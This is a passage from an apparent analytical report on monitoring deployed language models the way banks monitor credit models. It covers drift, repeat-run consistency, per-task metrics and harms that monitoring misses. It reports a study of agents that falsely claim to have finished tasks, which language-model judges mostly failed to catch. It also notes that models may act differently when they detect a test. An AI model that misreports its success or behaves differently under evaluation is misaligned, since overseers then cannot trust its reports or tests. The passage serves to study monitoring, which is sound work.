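The stored complaints run daily because vendors don't announce every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a service that automates a similar check by periodically querying hosted models and testing whether their answers still match a baseline. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set after any change of provider, version, numerical precision or settings, and pausing or rolling back if reliability drops materially.

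If a language model does the labelling, the company must also watch for drift in that model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes doing this with a second alarm that runs on a fixed set of human-labelled items.

### Bank-style monitoring of language models so far

In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) run the same prompt many times and record how often each answer appears. They then measure the distance between this distribution and a baseline. They also assign a loss to each wrong answer and calculate the expected loss, as a bank would for a loan.

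In one test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified the risk of a borrower whose debt payments were 40% of income. Under the rules given in the prompt, the correct answer was medium risk. Some wordings often led the model to answer high risk, and asking it to review its answer did not reliably help. With one prompt, it sometimes answered "high" first and corrected itself a few lines later, so the error rate depended on which answer the researchers counted.

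They suggest using the distances for monitoring but did not follow a model over time. Their tolerance would also need adjusting. In a second test, about the best music album, they counted an answer's share as changed if it differed by more than 6 percentage points between two sets of 50 runs. If the answer's true share is 90% in both sets, chance alone produces such a difference about a quarter of the time.

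In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran financial tasks repeatedly on language models and counted a number as changed if it moved by more than 5%, a common accounting threshold for material error. They also checked whether whole answers were identical. With randomness switched off, two small models gave the same answer in all 16 runs of each task. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs, and they classed it as unsuitable for regulated work.

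That conclusion is too strong, because 16 identical answers out of 16 are compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 81%, and one large model is little evidence about large models in general. Consistent answers also aren't necessarily accurate. Auditors have good reason to want reproducible answers, but a deployer could provide them by storing each answer instead of choosing a weaker model.

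*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses PSI and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to audit which brands language models recommend, and reports that commercial monitoring tools have adopted both. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested language models as financial classifiers and found only modest predictive value when the models were given no examples. It recommends calibration and cost-based cut-offs before anyone relies on the models.

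The methods therefore work technically, but these studies used repeated runs, fixed datasets or simulated shifts. They don't show that a trigger like those banks use has detected a real deterioration in a live language model early enough to matter.

### Assistants and agents with no single outcome

An open-ended assistant may draft a letter, explain a bill and write a program within an hour. These tasks share no common event to predict, so a single AUC or calibration slope would have little meaning. The deployer can still run a fixed reference set, track the mix of topics, and count events that make sense for any conversation, such as a customer asking for a human or an employee correcting the answer. The deployer can set graded zones like Basel's for these counts, though the counts depend on users' habits as well as the model's quality.

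An agent's own report of success is a poor outcome measure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When reviewers could check 10% of the runs, a simple detector based on the structure of each run found 72% of the false successes. The best language-model judge found 13%, barely more than the 10% expected from random selection, because the judges gave too much weight to confident wording. Half of the runs the detector flagged were false alarms, which is acceptable for choosing runs for a person to check but not for stopping an agent automatically.

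Small risks per step also add up over long tasks. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the chance of at least one harmful action in $T$ steps as $1-(1-h)^T$, where $h$ is the risk per step. At a risk of 0.1% per step, a 50-step task has a 4.9% chance of harm. A trigger set for single answers would therefore be much too lenient for an agent that works for hours without review.

Nagaraj and Lee think ongoing monitoring, one of the pillars of bank model-risk management, carries over only partly to general-purpose models, because attackers adapt and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. They also prove that monitoring cannot control irreversible harm, such as leaked data or an unrecoverable payment, and that only removing the agent's ability to cause such harm works. The proof assumes that no review can stop the action in time. They accept that their result is weaker when a person approves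 every payment before it leaves, because that review prevents some harm. Their conclusion seems right for actions that take effect immediately, because the alarm would go off after the loss.

### Monitoring by task, and the harms it misses

Because an assistant's work has no single outcome to measure, one option is to divide it into tasks and monitor each separately. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that banks should ask whether the whole deployed system is fit for its intended purpose, not only whether the underlying model does well on a public test. Monitoring each task also helps because an overall average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 90% of requests are about bills and 10% are about fraud. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91% on bills but falls from 80% to 65% on fraud, overall accuracy falls only from 89.0% to 88.4%.

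Separating tasks also lets the company set different error costs and cut-offs for each, but it leaves fewer labels per task. If the company divides 400 labels among ten tasks, each gets 40, and the standard error of a 10% rate becomes 4.7 points. A rise to 15% would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Running ten separate tests would also cause more false alarms. It is better to monitor the two or three tasks with the most expensive errors closely and check the rest with a reference set.

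However, these measures may miss the harms that matter most. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of published and industry sources, found that most monitoring relies on substitutes for real outcomes, such as shifts in inputs or scores from another model. Only two sources monitored changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The review concludes that current methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (2025) adds that experts miss rare but critical failures because they have time to read only a handful of outputs. It also warns that some experts may score too generously to get a model approved.

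This could happen with the complaints model even if the measures are good. Suppose 5% of the specialist cases, or 100 a month, come from customers writing in a second language, and the model ranks these cases no better than chance. Overall AUC would be only about 0.017 lower, roughly one standard error of the quarterly estimate. A random sample of 400 complaints would include about two of these cases. The company could fail this group every month without any measure in the plan raising an alert, unless somebody reported a serious case.

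Labelling more random complaints is an inefficient way to find such a failure. If the company suspects one, labelling 400 complaints from that group alone would confirm or rule it out much sooner. The company can't target harms that nobody has thought of in this way, and random samples can miss them. If reviewers find no serious error in 400 random cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 150 complaints a month. Reports from customers and staff are therefore a better way to find these harms, and each confirmed case can be added to the stored complaints used in the test that the model has to pass every day.
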